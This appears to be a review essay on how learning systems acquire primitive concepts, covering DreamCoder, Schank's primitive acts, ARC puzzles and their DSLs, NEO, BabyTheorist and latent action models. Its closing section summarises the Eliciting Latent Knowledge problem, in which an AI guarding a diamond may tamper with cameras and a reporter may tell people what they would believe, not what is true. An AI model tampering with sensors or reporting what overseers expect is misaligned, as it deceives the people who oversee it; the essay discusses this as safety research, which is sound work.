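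That may be right, but the comparison favours people, because the researchers pooled everyone's helpers and used the most common ones. Pooling removes individual mistakes, so these helpers may be better than the ones a typical participant saved. The researchers also didn't build a model that predicts future tasks, so the experiment shows that compressing the past doesn't fully explain people's choices, but not that prediction does. The difference between compression and prediction matters less in DreamCoder's own experiments, because the system returns to the same set of tasks in every cycle and doesn't need to predict new ones.

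### Schank's primitives, rediscovered or relabelled?

In 1972, the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed that any event people talk about can be broken down into about 11 primitive acts, including transferring possession, moving something and passing on information. He chose them by hand, and critics called them arbitrary. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) reports that a version of DreamCoder's method recovers several of these acts by compression alone.

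Balogh's system describes an event by the facts that are true before and after it. When John gives Mary a book, "John has book" becomes "Mary has book". The system starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove one, move one from one owner to another, or change a value. To describe the gift, it selects the "move" operator and fills four slots (John, Mary, "has" and the book), which takes 5 units. A specialized operator with "has" already filled in takes 4. In a set of 500 artificial events, 110 were of this kind, so the new operator saved 110 units, while adding it took only 5. Balogh identifies this operator with Schank's transfer of possession.

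The data already included the relation "has", along with "location", "knows" and "consumed". The artificial events came from 14 templates that Balogh had sorted largely by Schank's categories. The system identified which of these relations occur often enough to justify a special operator, which is much easier than discovering that possession is a useful way to describe what happens between people.

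Balogh regards the tests on real-world data as more important. One used GLUCOSE, a collection of explanations of events in short stories. Before any learning, a conversion step sorted the changes in the stories into types. The learned operators have the same shares:

| Type of change | Share in the converted data | Share of operator use |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Possession | 20.2% | 20.2% |
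| Emotion | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Location | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Knowledge | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The agreement is this close because the operators largely reproduce the types assigned during conversion. Balogh anticipates the objection that the system merely groups events by relation, and replies that the system keeps an operator only if it saves more bits than are needed to encode it. That requirement filters out rare relations, but the list of relations still reflects human judgment.

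Balogh also argues that the operators are universal, because a library learned from one collection works on another. The second collection was ATOMIC, in which crowd workers described the causes and effects of everyday events. The library learned from GLUCOSE needed 35.7 bits per ATOMIC event, slightly more than the 35.0 for ATOMIC's own library. But the four starting operators also needed 35.7 bits, so the GLUCOSE library gave no measurable advantage. ATOMIC's library gave a small gain on GLUCOSE, needing 33.1 bits per event, compared with 33.6 for the starting operators and 32.2 for GLUCOSE's own library.

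## ARC puzzles: hand-written, machine-written and absent languages

François Chollet, then at Google, took the basic concepts for his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) from developmental psychology, whereas Schank had picked his primitive acts himself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet presented ARC as a fair way to compare people and machines, because its puzzles rely only on knowledge that everyone is supposed to have.

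Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the input into the output in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. Chollet avoided using a program to generate most of the 1,000 puzzles, so that nobody could solve the whole set by reconstructing the generator.

ARC assumes the core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), Spelke and Kinzler described four main systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space. They also considered a fifth for social life, and later work lists six. Chollet's version for grids is more specific:

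| Core knowledge | What it means in ARC |
|---|---|
| Objects | Cells that touch or share a colour belong together, an object persists under noise or behind another object, and objects affect each other on contact |
| Goals | A grid can look like the result of somebody trying to do something, such as steering a line round obstacles |
| Numbers | Counting, sorting by size, adding and subtracting, with quantities up to about ten |
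| Geometry | Lines, symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, copying |

Chollet calls this knowledge innate, while *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a later competition, describes it as knowledge children acquire, typically before the age of four. Four-year-olds have spent years watching objects, so some of this knowledge may come from experience, in which case a machine might be able to learn it too. Chollet lists as one of ARC's weaknesses that researchers don't know exactly what is innate or whether ARC captures it.

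### Whose skill is it?

Chollet argues for listing the assumed knowledge because a developer can give a system any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is good at learning. We can't infer that about a chess program, because the intelligence may all have been in the researchers who wrote it. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions, applies the same argument to knowledge about a particular task. If a system has a lot of this knowledge and people don't, a high score measures how clever the developer was.

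By this standard, some of the credit for EMPA's speed at learning video games goes to whoever wrote its 14 collision effects. Chollet still accepts built-in knowledge, as long as people and machines start with the same knowledge, and he suggested that an ARC solver might begin with core knowledge hard-coded in what he called a "human-like reasoning DSL". He also kept some of the test puzzles secret so that developers couldn't hard-code the answers, though they could still hard-code the concepts, which he had published.

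Michael Hodel wrote a DSL for ARC, with 160 functions and a solution for each of the 400 public training puzzles. This took several months, according to a company blog post, Agemo's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*. *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (mdda, 2024) describes the aim as expressing any ARC puzzle with a small number of widely useful functions. In *Domain-Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), Hodel explains that he added a function if it kept recurring or made the solutions shorter, and dropped functions he rarely used. He was doing by hand roughly what DreamCoder's compression does automatically.

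The resulting language is fitted to those 400 puzzles and contains more than core knowledge. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) regards core knowledge as the obvious basis for solving ARC, because more complex abstractions probably wouldn't be accessible to most people. Many of Hodel's functions do count as core knowledge, such as those that find objects, rotate a grid or pick the most common colour. Others convert one data type into another or combine two functions into a third, which one wouldn't expect a four-year-old to know.

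### One puzzle in two languages

In one of the training puzzles, the output is twice as wide and twice as high as the input. The input appears in the top left corner, and the other three corners contain copies of it, each turned a further 90 degrees clockwise. With letters for colours and a 2-by-2 input:

```
input      output

A B        A B C A
C D        C D D B
           B D D C
           A C B A
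```

Hodel's language has functions for rotating grids and joining them, so the solution takes six lines. In simplified notation:

```
x1     = rotate(input, 90)
x2     = rotate(input, 180)
x3     = rotate(input, 270)
top    = beside(input, x1)
bottom = beside(x3, x2)
output = above(top, bottom)
```

A program could also calculate the colour of each output cell separately. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, describes a language that works closer to this level. Turning every coloured cell red takes four instructions in it, which check which cells are black, choose the new colours, discard the results of the check and write the colours to the grid. For the rotation puzzle, if $n$ is the side of the input, $m$ is $2n - 1$, and rows and columns count from 0, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ gets this colour:

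```
if r < n:    if c < n:  input[r, c]       otherwise:  input[m-c, r]
otherwise:   if c < n:  input[c, m-r]     otherwise:  input[m-r, m-c]
```

Both programs give the same output for every square input, but only the first refers to rotation. To compare their lengths, suppose every name in a language takes the same number of bits. The first program's language has 161 names (160 functions and the input), so each takes about 7.3 bits. Written as one nested expression, the first program uses ten names (six functions, and the input four times), so it takes 73 bits. The second uses 32 names. If the cell language has only 16 names, each takes 4 bits and the program takes 128.

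As in the number game, the extra bits make the program both less probable and harder to find. Here there are 55 extra bits, a factor of about 36 quadrillion.

### Reproducing people's mistakes

If people think in something like Hodel's language, their wrong answers should also correspond to programs in it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tested this on answers that over 1,700 people gave to 800 ARC puzzles. They first removed answers that looked like slips, such as a grid with one or two wrong cells, and answers that copied one of the grids on the screen. That left 7,402 wrong answers.

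For each wrong answer, they gave a language model the puzzle, a description of the DSL, a correct program and the wrong grid. The model had to suggest replacements for a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong grid. It had 15 tries, with a limit of two, four or eight lines. After each try, software deleted any line that no longer affected the output, ran the program and kept it only if it reproduced the person's answer. (On grids of ten cells or more, up to two cells could differ.)

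This reproduced 49.1% of the attempts. On the training puzzles, it reproduced 52.5%, while an exhaustive search through over 16 million single-line changes reproduced only 25.8%. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people often infer programs similar in structure to the correct one, and that wrong answers aren't just idiosyncratic failures. That conclusion is reasonable for the half they could reproduce. The other half may come from rules that the DSL expresses poorly, from rules further from the correct one, or from no rule at all.

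A program that reproduces an answer need not be the rule behind it. To check their method, the researchers made 148 wrong answers by altering correct programs. With up to three edits allowed, the method found a program for all but one of the answers, but it recovered the actual altered program only about two-thirds of the time. For example, a square whose centre keeps its old colour could come from recolouring only the surrounding background, or from drawing a ring and forgetting the middle. For real people's answers, nobody knows which program is the right one, so a match shows only that the program gives the same answer as the person.

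Some of the recovered rules are very plausible, though. In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which agrees with the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the reproduced attempts correspond to programs that, like this one, fit only some of the examples. On the training puzzles, these programs were more likely to fit the first examples than the last (41% against 17%). People may try rules in order and stop early, although LeGris and colleagues note that puzzle designers may also tend to put simpler examples first.

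Another 1.7% fit every example but still gave the wrong output. These people extended the pattern differently from the designer, as a speaker of "grue" might.

### Do people simplify?

On the training puzzles, the programs for people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can replace or delete lines but not add them. As a control, the researchers asked for edited programs that produce the correct answer, and those were 5.2% shorter. On the other 400 puzzles, the programs for errors were 24.3% shorter and the control programs 2.7% shorter. The researchers interpret the gap between the two as evidence that people often adopt rules simpler than the correct one, perhaps because the correct rule takes more effort to find or check.

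All these lengths are in lines of Hodel's language. Two common errors on the rotation puzzle show what difference that can make. Some people copied the input four times without rotating it, and others used mirror images instead of rotations:

| Answer | Edited program, compared with the correct one | Lines if written from scratch | Names needed cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rotations | | 6 | 32 |
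| Mirror images | Same length | 4 | 11 |
| Plain copies | 4 lines shorter | 2 | 7 |

(The last two columns assume that the mirrored output is symmetrical both ways, and that the cell language has terms for the smaller of two numbers and for remainders.)

Plain copies are simpler by every measure, so calling that error a simplification seems safe. Mirror images are simpler in both languages, but the study's measure shows no change because the mirror-image program is an edited version of the rotation program. The study can therefore miss a real simplification, since a program written from scratch could mirror the input once, join the input to its mirror image, flip the result and stack the two.

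A wrong program can also be much shorter than the correct one largely because the DSL lacks a function. In another puzzle, the solver must find which of eight rotations and reflections makes a piece fit with some coloured cells around it. A common error matches a program that always uses the same reflection and so does without 14 lines of the correct program. But if the DSL had a single function for turning a piece until it fits, the correct program would be nearly as short as the wrong one. People may well think of "turn it until it fits" as a single idea, in which case those who made this error chose a wrong rule but not a much simpler one.

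LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that Hodel designed the DSL to solve ARC and not to model thinking, that some of its functions have no clear counterpart in the mind, and that the correct program is only one of many ways to write the rule. They suggest that library learning might produce a better vocabulary. They defend their result by pointing out that Hodel wrote the training solutions independently of their study, and that the result holds for the other 400 puzzles, whose solutions came from a language model. This eases the worry that Hodel wrote his programs in an unusual way, but it does little to address the worry about vocabulary, because the model had to use the same 160 functions and saw five of Hodel's solutions as examples each time.

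The control could also be stricter. The correct program already gives the correct answer, so it needs no changes, whereas producing a wrong answer always requires changing it. Almost any change that breaks the program can cut off several lines. This may also be why longer programs shrank more, which the researchers take as a hint that people simplify when a rule takes a lot of effort. A better control would use wrong answers that nobody gave. If programs for those shrank just as much, we could infer little about people from the shortening.

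The results for language models are somewhat better evidence that effort plays a part. LeGris and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-OSS-120B's errors on 56 puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort. The shortening beyond the control was 18.6 percentage points at high effort, 23.3 at medium and 29.3 at low. The puzzles, the DSL and the control were the same each time, so a gap in the vocabulary can't easily explain the trend. But more of the low-effort errors fitted none of the researchers' categories, so some of them may have been more badly broken.

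The study provides stronger evidence for the direction of the effect in people than for its size. Translating the correct programs into a second language and repeating the analysis could show how much the result depends on the vocabulary.

### What a readable program costs

Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, built a second language for ARC to measure how much accuracy a solver loses if it has to produce a program and not just an answer. They used ARC-AGI-2, a newer and harder version of ARC.

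They began with two languages they had designed. One worked on whole grids and individual pixels, and the other divided each grid into a hierarchy of objects. Neither could express enough of the training puzzles. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro name the one to three most important concepts in each of the 1,000 training puzzles. With help from Claude Code, a programming assistant, they added functions in six stages, starting with the concepts that covered the most puzzles, and merged recurring code. The final language has 91 functions, of which 24% work on pixels, 27% on the rectangles around objects, and 49% on objects and relations.

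Objects and relations made up half the vocabulary when language models did much of the writing. This isn't independent evidence that such concepts are natural to any learner, because people had made the puzzles around objects, the models were trained on human writing, and one of the two early languages already included objects.

The main experiment used 120 puzzles that the researchers hadn't looked at while building the DSL. When Gemini 3.5 Flash only had to produce the output grid, it solved 93. When it had to write a program in the DSL, the best method solved 68. The comparison slightly favours producing grids directly, which got nearly 17 model calls per puzzle, while writing programs got at most 16.

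Of the 28 puzzles that the model solved only by drawing the grid, 27 had at least one program that reproduced every example but failed on the new input. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute this to the puzzles, whose examples are compatible with countless rules. People settle on the intended rule because of what they already expect. Chollet anticipated part of this in 2019, when he wrote that picking the simplest program that fits the examples probably wouldn't be enough.

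The vocabulary accounts for only a small part of the loss. The researchers repeated the test with a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and also let it write ordinary Python. These are the scores out of 120 (with part credit for puzzles that have several test grids):

| What the model has to produce | 1 sample | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| The output grid | 94.9 | 110.2 |
| Any Python program | 55.3 | 73.0 |
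| A program in the 91-function DSL | 47.2 | 67.0 |

With eight samples, requiring a program reduces the number of puzzles solved by 37, and requiring the DSL reduces it by another six. The DSL does have advantages. A reader only needs to learn 91 functions, and automatic search improves DSL programs more than free-form Python (by 9.2 puzzles compared with 6.1, starting from two programs by the weaker model).

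These figures may overstate how much accuracy is lost by writing a program instead of drawing the grid directly. All 120 puzzles are public, and the researchers can't rule out that the models saw them in training. A remembered answer would probably help more with drawing a grid than with writing a general program. The researchers also didn't try letting the model answer first and then write a program that explains its answer, which might lose much less accuracy.

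When the researchers ran their evolutionary search with the same 91 functions but no language model, it found no program that fitted the examples of any of the 120 puzzles. The functions make the right programs short, but something still has to suggest which functions to combine. Hodel did this by hand, and DreamCoder used a trained network. The researchers used a language model, which also brought in whatever it had learned from human text.

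### Solving puzzles without a DSL

Some systems have no hand-written language. Ouellette mentions the Latent Program Network, a neural network from 2024 that learns whatever basic operations it needs from the training puzzles. To see how well a network copes without a DSL, he trained several systems on 14 kinds of puzzle, built from operations such as recolouring, flipping and shifting, and tested them on seven kinds that combined the same operations in new ways.

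One system was a small language model trained only on puzzles, without the usual pretraining. It predicted output grids directly and got some extra training on the examples of each test puzzle. It learned from 800,000 pairs of grids, while Ouellette's own system, which writes programs in a DSL of 34 functions, learned from 200,000. Ouellette's system still did best on the new combinations. He concludes that extra training on a test puzzle's examples mainly helps a network use what it has already learned.

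This is some evidence that a suitable vocabulary helps with recombination. But Ouellette generated the puzzles with programs that his language can express, so the test suits that language, much as VGDL games suited EMPA. His system also learned from the correct programs, step by step, while the other network was given only grids. BPL had the same kind of advantage over the networks it was compared with, because it had pen recordings and they had only images.

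Large language models also work without a DSL, and their scores have risen quickly. In 2025, Ouellette wrote that no AI system had scored above 29% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the correct grids for 92% of the public test puzzles, though the two figures may come from different puzzle sets. LeGris and colleagues report that the most capable models score close to the maximum on the original ARC. Even Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, got 80.6% of the training puzzles right, while people get about 59.9% right on their first attempt.

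The scores don't show that objects, counting and symmetry emerge by themselves in a large enough network, because human concepts could have entered the training in several ways. One is human writing about objects, which Rodionov's game-playing agent could also draw on. The ARC puzzles and Hodel's 400 solutions are also public. The programmer mdda has even rewritten Hodel's DSL so that language models can read it more easily.

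Researchers also use the DSLs to generate training data for networks. For each training puzzle, Hodel wrote a program that generates unlimited new examples. According to a description quoted in Santilli's *re arc*, a typical generator calls the DSL's functions 22 times. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that the most successful methods for ARC-AGI-2 use DSLs mainly to produce large sets of ARC-like puzzles for training. A network may have been trained on thousands of grids produced by a "rotate" function, even though it contains no function of that name. In Chollet's terms, the developer can then get skill from training data instead of built-in knowledge.

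A correct grid also reveals little about the concepts used to produce it. Chollet predicted, while calling his claims highly speculative, that a human-level ARC solver would be easy to work with because it would share people's starting knowledge and behave as they expect. The evidence so far is mixed. LeGris and colleagues found that people and language models make similar kinds of errors, most often by basing a choice on the wrong feature. But how hard a puzzle was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for the models (0.30 to 0.34). The correlations between models were higher (0.49 to 0.82), although three of the four were the same model at different levels of effort.

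To show that the concepts arose without human input, researchers would need a network that had learned from neither human text nor puzzles designed around human concepts. They would also need evidence from inside the network, as with V-JEPA. Benchmarks that hide the puzzle language from the learner remove one of these sources of help, but a person still chooses the hidden language.

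## Learning the primitives from observation alone

The examples in an ARC puzzle are grouped, so the solver can tell which grids share a rule. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes both this grouping and the language of hand-chosen primitives. In its Learning-to-Theorize setting, a network gets one image from before a change and one from after it, then moves on to an unrelated pair. A short hidden program produced each "after" image. The network has to discover for itself which operations the program used, in what order, and which other pairs involve the same ones.

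In the simplest test, an object sits on a 10-by-10 grid, and the hidden operations move it one cell up, down, left or right. Programs of up to three steps can produce 24 displacements. At the hardest setting, the training pairs include only 11 of them, such as three cells up, or one down and one right. "Up" is the only single step that appears by itself, so the network has to infer the other three from longer moves.

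### How NEO explains a change

The Neural Theorizer (NEO) model has a codebook, a numbered list of codes that mean nothing at first. Suppose an object moves one cell right and one cell down. An encoder turns the before-image into a list of numbers called the state. A second network compares the state with the after-image and picks a code, perhaps number 4. A third network, the executor, combines the state with code 4 to calculate a new state, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. If that picture shows the object one cell further right, it still differs from the after-image, so NEO picks another code, perhaps number 2, and the executor moves the object down. NEO's program for this pair of images is then "4, 2".

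Two features are meant to keep a code's effect consistent. First, the same executor handles every pair, so a code means whatever the executor does with it. Second, NEO uses state grounding: it turns each intermediate state into a picture and back, and training penalizes any difference between the original and resulting states, so each intermediate state should still describe a possible picture. When Baek and colleagues removed state grounding, NEO's scores on the grid fell to zero.

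NEO also has to decide how many steps to use. It picks the number $k$ that minimizes

$$\lambda^k \times (\text{error after } k \text{ steps})$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ by hand. At $\lambda = 1.2$, two extra steps multiply a program's error by 1.44, so a three-step program beats a one-step program only if its error before this penalty is at least 31% lower.

### Results on new and longer programs

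A program could reproduce an after-image without capturing any general rule. To check for this, Baek and colleagues took the program that NEO inferred from one pair, ran it on a different before-image, and counted how often the result was exactly right. These are the results at the hardest training setting, for the grid and for a second test in which the hidden operations multiply a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7:

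| | Familiar programs | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: NEO | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Grid: NEO with 64 tries | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Grid: one code per program | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication: NEO | 79% | 35% | 4% |
| Multiplication: NEO with 1,024 tries | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Multiplication: one code per program | 67% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

(With several tries, NEO samples many programs, keeps those that reproduce the first pair, and uses the most common one.)

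The network with one code per program memorized the training moves and couldn't combine them. Another version, which used a list of continuous numbers instead of codes, reproduced 97.5% of familiar after-images on the grid but transferred to a new before-image only 0.1% of the time, probably because the numbers described the after-image and not the change.

NEO's poor result on long multiplications seems to come from search rather than missing operations. To explain how 73 became 273,750, it has to find six factors (2, 3 and four 5s) and calculate each intermediate number exactly. Allowing more tries helps a lot, which wouldn't happen if the codebook lacked one of the factors.

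A third test used small photos and eight editing operations, such as rotating or brightening the picture. On new combinations, NEO's average error was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the best alternative and 0.21 for leaving the photo unchanged. This advantage is real but much less impressive than the grid results.

### Do the codes match the designers' operations?

On the grid, NEO learned the primitives almost perfectly. For each of the four single-cell moves, it had a code that reproduced the move, including the three moves that never appeared alone. This remained true when the researchers enlarged the codebook from 6 codes to 36, enough to give every training displacement its own code.

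But the match depends on $\lambda$. With 36 codes and $\lambda$ at 1.2, NEO's codes could reproduce only 21% of the single-step moves, and many codes stood for composite moves. At 1.0, most codes matched the designers' operations, and a few were composites such as "right and down".

One would expect this from a rule that counts steps but, unlike DreamCoder's, doesn't penalize extra codes. Writing each of the 11 training displacements once takes 27 steps with four single-cell codes but 11 with a separate code for each displacement, so a strong preference for short programs leads to memorization. Baek and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as greater than 1, but their settings list 0.95 for the two harder versions of the grid test, a value that slightly favours longer programs. A preference for short programs therefore can't be why NEO found single-cell moves in those versions.

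The grid is probably part of the reason for the conceptual match. A cell is the smallest distance an object can move, and state grounding discourages anything in between. Multiplication also has smallest steps, because whole numbers break into primes in only one way. Photo editing has no such units. When three of the eight editing operations never appeared alone, NEO recovered all three, but when five never did, the researchers report that it discovered three. So the best evidence for a conceptual match comes from material that people had already divided into units. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the codes are "not guaranteed to align with human-interpretable concepts".

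The researchers also trained NEO's encoder and decoder before showing it any pairs, using two million single grids for the grid test.

### BabyTheorist

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes most of NEO's designers, turns the setting into a harder benchmark. The images are 15-by-15 grids with coloured objects. Each step of a hidden program has a selector, which determines which object to change, and an operation, such as rotating the object, recolouring it or lining it up with another.

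There are eight levels. Most Level 1 programs have one or two steps, while Level 8 programs most often have nine. At each level, a learner trains on 250,000 separate before-and-after pairs and then takes a test of 10,000 tasks. In each task, the learner sees two to five pairs that share a program and must produce that program's result on a new grid. It must get 80% of the tasks exactly right to continue, and it can skip a level's training if it passes the test beforehand.

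None of the seven baselines got past Level 2. Only NEO passed Level 1, and only with single objects. It didn't do so reliably, since the settings for Level 2 list only two of its three training runs.

The score in this table adds up the percentages from every level attempted, so the maximum is 800. The last two columns are for a separate learner that received the true operations:

| Objects | Operations | NEO's score | Score with the true language | Levels passed with it |
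|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 137 | 680 | 8 |
| 1 | 8, rising to 11 | 138 | 500 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 37 | 332 | 3 |
| 3 | 11, rising to 14 | 23 | 53 | 0 |

NEO's use of several codes did help. On two-step tasks with one object, it got 88% right, compared with 62% for a network with one code per program.

But NEO's codes didn't always have the same effect. In three cases the researchers picked out, a code applied after a rotation should have moved an object 4, 5 and 5 cells, but moved it 3, 3 and 4. Turning the intermediate state into a picture and back before applying the code fixed these cases, but broke three others that had been correct. These examples don't show how common the problem is. But if a code's effect depends on hidden details of the state, someone reading NEO's programs can't rely on it to mean "move", even if it usually does.

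The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not been trained on the benchmark. It got 51% to 64% of the first 100 tasks right at Level 1, depending on the mode. With two or three objects, it did better than any network trained on the 250,000 pairs. Like the language models that solve ARC puzzles, it could presumably draw on human writing about objects and rotations.

### How much does the true language help?

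The learner in the last two columns starts from the before-image, picks a selector and an operation, and gets the exact result from the benchmark's software. During training, it earns a reward for getting closer to the after-image. During testing, it searches for a program of up to 17 steps that reproduces all the examples. It passed every level of the simplest mode, where NEO got no further than Level 2.

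Baek and colleagues say this isn't a matched comparison, because the learner never has to discover the operations or learn what they do. They also chose some of its settings using the public test tasks, which may have raised its scores. The software groups touching cells into objects, so in the modes with several objects, the learner is given the objects as well as the operations.

The most informative result is from before this learner had trained. With the true language, search alone got about 85% right on Level 1 with one object, enough to pass. NEO got about 86% after training on 250,000 pairs. For short programs, having the right operations helped roughly as much as all of NEO's training. The search procedure explains some of this result, but it relied on operations that people had supplied.

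Search alone failed with three objects, even when it used the true language. Each step has 8 choices in the simplest mode and 216 in the hardest, so the number of three-step programs rises from 512 to about 10 million. Search alone also failed with the 91-function language for ARC.

### The first object or the rightmost?

In the two-object mode, NEO often made the right change to the wrong object. This happened in 25% of the one-step tasks where only one object should have changed. In one of them, the hidden rule was to change the first object in scan order, which goes through the grid the way one reads a page, from left to right and top to bottom. NEO changed the rightmost object. In simplified form, the task looked like this:

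```
example 1      example 2      new grid

. . . X        . . X .        X . . .
. . . .        . . . .        . . . .
Y . . .        Y . . .        . . . Y
```

The hidden rule and "rightmost" both select X in the two examples, but in the new grid the hidden rule selects X and "rightmost" selects Y. NEO had reproduced both examples exactly, but they fit the two rules equally well.

If the selection rules that fit the existing examples give different answers for the new grid, BabyTheorist's ambiguity check adds examples, up to five. But in this mode the hidden language has only "first" and "second" in scan order, so the check evidently doesn't cover "rightmost". The task therefore has a single right answer only for someone who already knows the list of selectors.

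Baek and colleagues conclude that learners need to learn the environment's conventions for selecting objects. It's hard to see how they could learn these from one-step training pairs. A pair shows only that X changed, and the learner doesn't know which other pairs share the rule. If the hidden programs choose the first and second objects equally often, languages with "first" and "second" or with "leftmost" and "rightmost" predict the same stream of pairs, so even 250 million pairs wouldn't distinguish them. Longer programs may provide some evidence, because an object keeps its number when it moves but can stop being the rightmost.

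This is the grue problem on a benchmark, where an answer can be scored as wrong. NEO's answer might even be the more human one, although the researchers didn't test people. The only evidence is the final grid, so it's also possible that NEO didn't use a rule about position and the executor changed the wrong object.

Learning to separate the objects didn't solve the problem, since a learner that has found the objects still needs a rule for choosing between them. One baseline divides each grid into objects and infers a change for each. In the three-object mode, it scored 5 points higher than a similar network that doesn't separate objects, but in the two-object mode it scored 7 points lower.

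Even a perfect score on BabyTheorist would show only that a model's behaviour matches a language people designed, because the test checks the output grid and the researchers deliberately allow any internal representation. Some of that hidden language's conventions are also rather odd. For example, an object always moves by its own height or width, so an object two cells high moves up by two cells. GPT-5.6 Sol moved one such object up three cells and got the task wrong. Baek and colleagues describe the benchmark as intentionally narrow, with simple grids, few operations and no randomness, and they limit their conclusions to that setting.

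### Other attempts to learn operations

Some recent systems give the learner a little more information. The Neural Language Interpreter, introduced in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), also trains a codebook and an executor together, but its examples come in groups that share a program. This means a learner can at least check whether "first" or "rightmost" holds across several cases. The system works with sequences of symbols, not images. Unlike NEO, it is penalized for using many different codes, which discourages it from giving every task its own code.

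In one test, the system learned to shift a sequence of 20 symbols by one to five places and then had to shift it by six to ten. Its first guesses were always wrong, and none of the competing networks got more than 3% right. Macfarlane and colleagues report strong results once the system could improve its guesses step by step at test time. As with NEO's multiplications, having reusable codes wasn't enough without a good way to search for combinations of them.

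The same problem is harder in video. Researchers train latent action models to encode what changed between two frames, hoping that the codes will correspond to actions, such as a robot moving its arm. But frames also change because the camera shakes or someone walks past. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version of these models and connected it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This suggests that the codes could capture a large movement in the background before a small movement of the hand.

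*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learner can't, in general, recover the true action from observation alone, because different causes can produce the same change in the picture. If everything on the screen shifts left, either the scene moved left or the camera turned right. The paper also argues that objects aren't always the right unit, since a change can affect part of an object or several objects at once.

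Their model instead learns a codebook of small local changes, such as an edge shifting within one patch of the image. When they tested the codebook on a simulated body with a different shape, its error rose by 49%, compared with 65% for a model that uses a single code for the whole change. They still needed 32 action-labelled recordings to connect the codes to real actions. These learned primitives transfer reasonably well but look less familiar than DooD's strokes, since few people would describe a video as a collection of shifting edges.

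Other researchers have looked for extra information that would make the actions recoverable. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, by Lachapelle (2025), analyses when one method of this type can succeed and suggests why discrete codes work well in practice. According to *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026), knowing who is acting in each recording can help. Different people choose different actions in the same situation, and if their identity affects the next frame only through those actions, comparing people can reveal what the actions are.

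According to *OneLA* (2026), the underlying decision is which visual changes to treat as similar. Existing methods often make this decision using outlines of the agent, measurements of how pixels move, or action labels. *OneLA* uses none of these while learning its codes, and relies instead on built-in assumptions about the codes' geometry. These assumptions are much more general than a list of strokes or collision effects, but they do less to steer a learner toward grouping changes the way people do.

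## Would primitives learned at scale match human concepts?

If a large AI system learns its own way of grouping what it sees, people may be unable to trust its answers to simple questions about the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (unrelated to the ARC puzzles), describes this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report what it knows, even if its concepts differ from ours.

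Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to footage that people like. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whether or not one is there. The predictor can't predict such footage without computing that the tampering will happen, so that information must be somewhere inside it.

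People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, which limits the obvious solution of training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. Two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those situations. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor's internal state indicates about the diamond, while the other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

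| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera shows it | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Someone steals it in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| Someone steals it after tampering that no person could detect | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data cover only the first two rows, where the reporters agree. The doubling and binary programs for powers of two also agreed on every available example, but in that case it didn't matter which one the learner found.

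### When the predictor has no word for "diamond"

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. AI assistants could also teach people more science, so that they understand more situations. But some knowledge may be much easier to acquire by training a network than by doing science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take far fewer resources to train than one that also explains why they fold that way. The predictor might then encode a weakness in the camera's transistors that people and their assistants never discover.

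People could instead label the data using the most predictive model they can find. The main obstacle then is the mismatch of ontologies, because the best model may have no terms for "diamond" or "robber". People using it could describe the footage but wouldn't know how to answer questions about anything else.

A translation could still exist. If the predictor records what is at every point in a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres, with points a centimetre apart, it stores 75 million points, but a few lines of code can loop over them and find the diamond. Translation is much harder if the predictor stores the information irregularly, because the translator needs many special cases. Training could favour simple reporters, but this helps only if translating is simpler than simulating a person. The size of the human simulator depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while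 the translator may keep getting longer.

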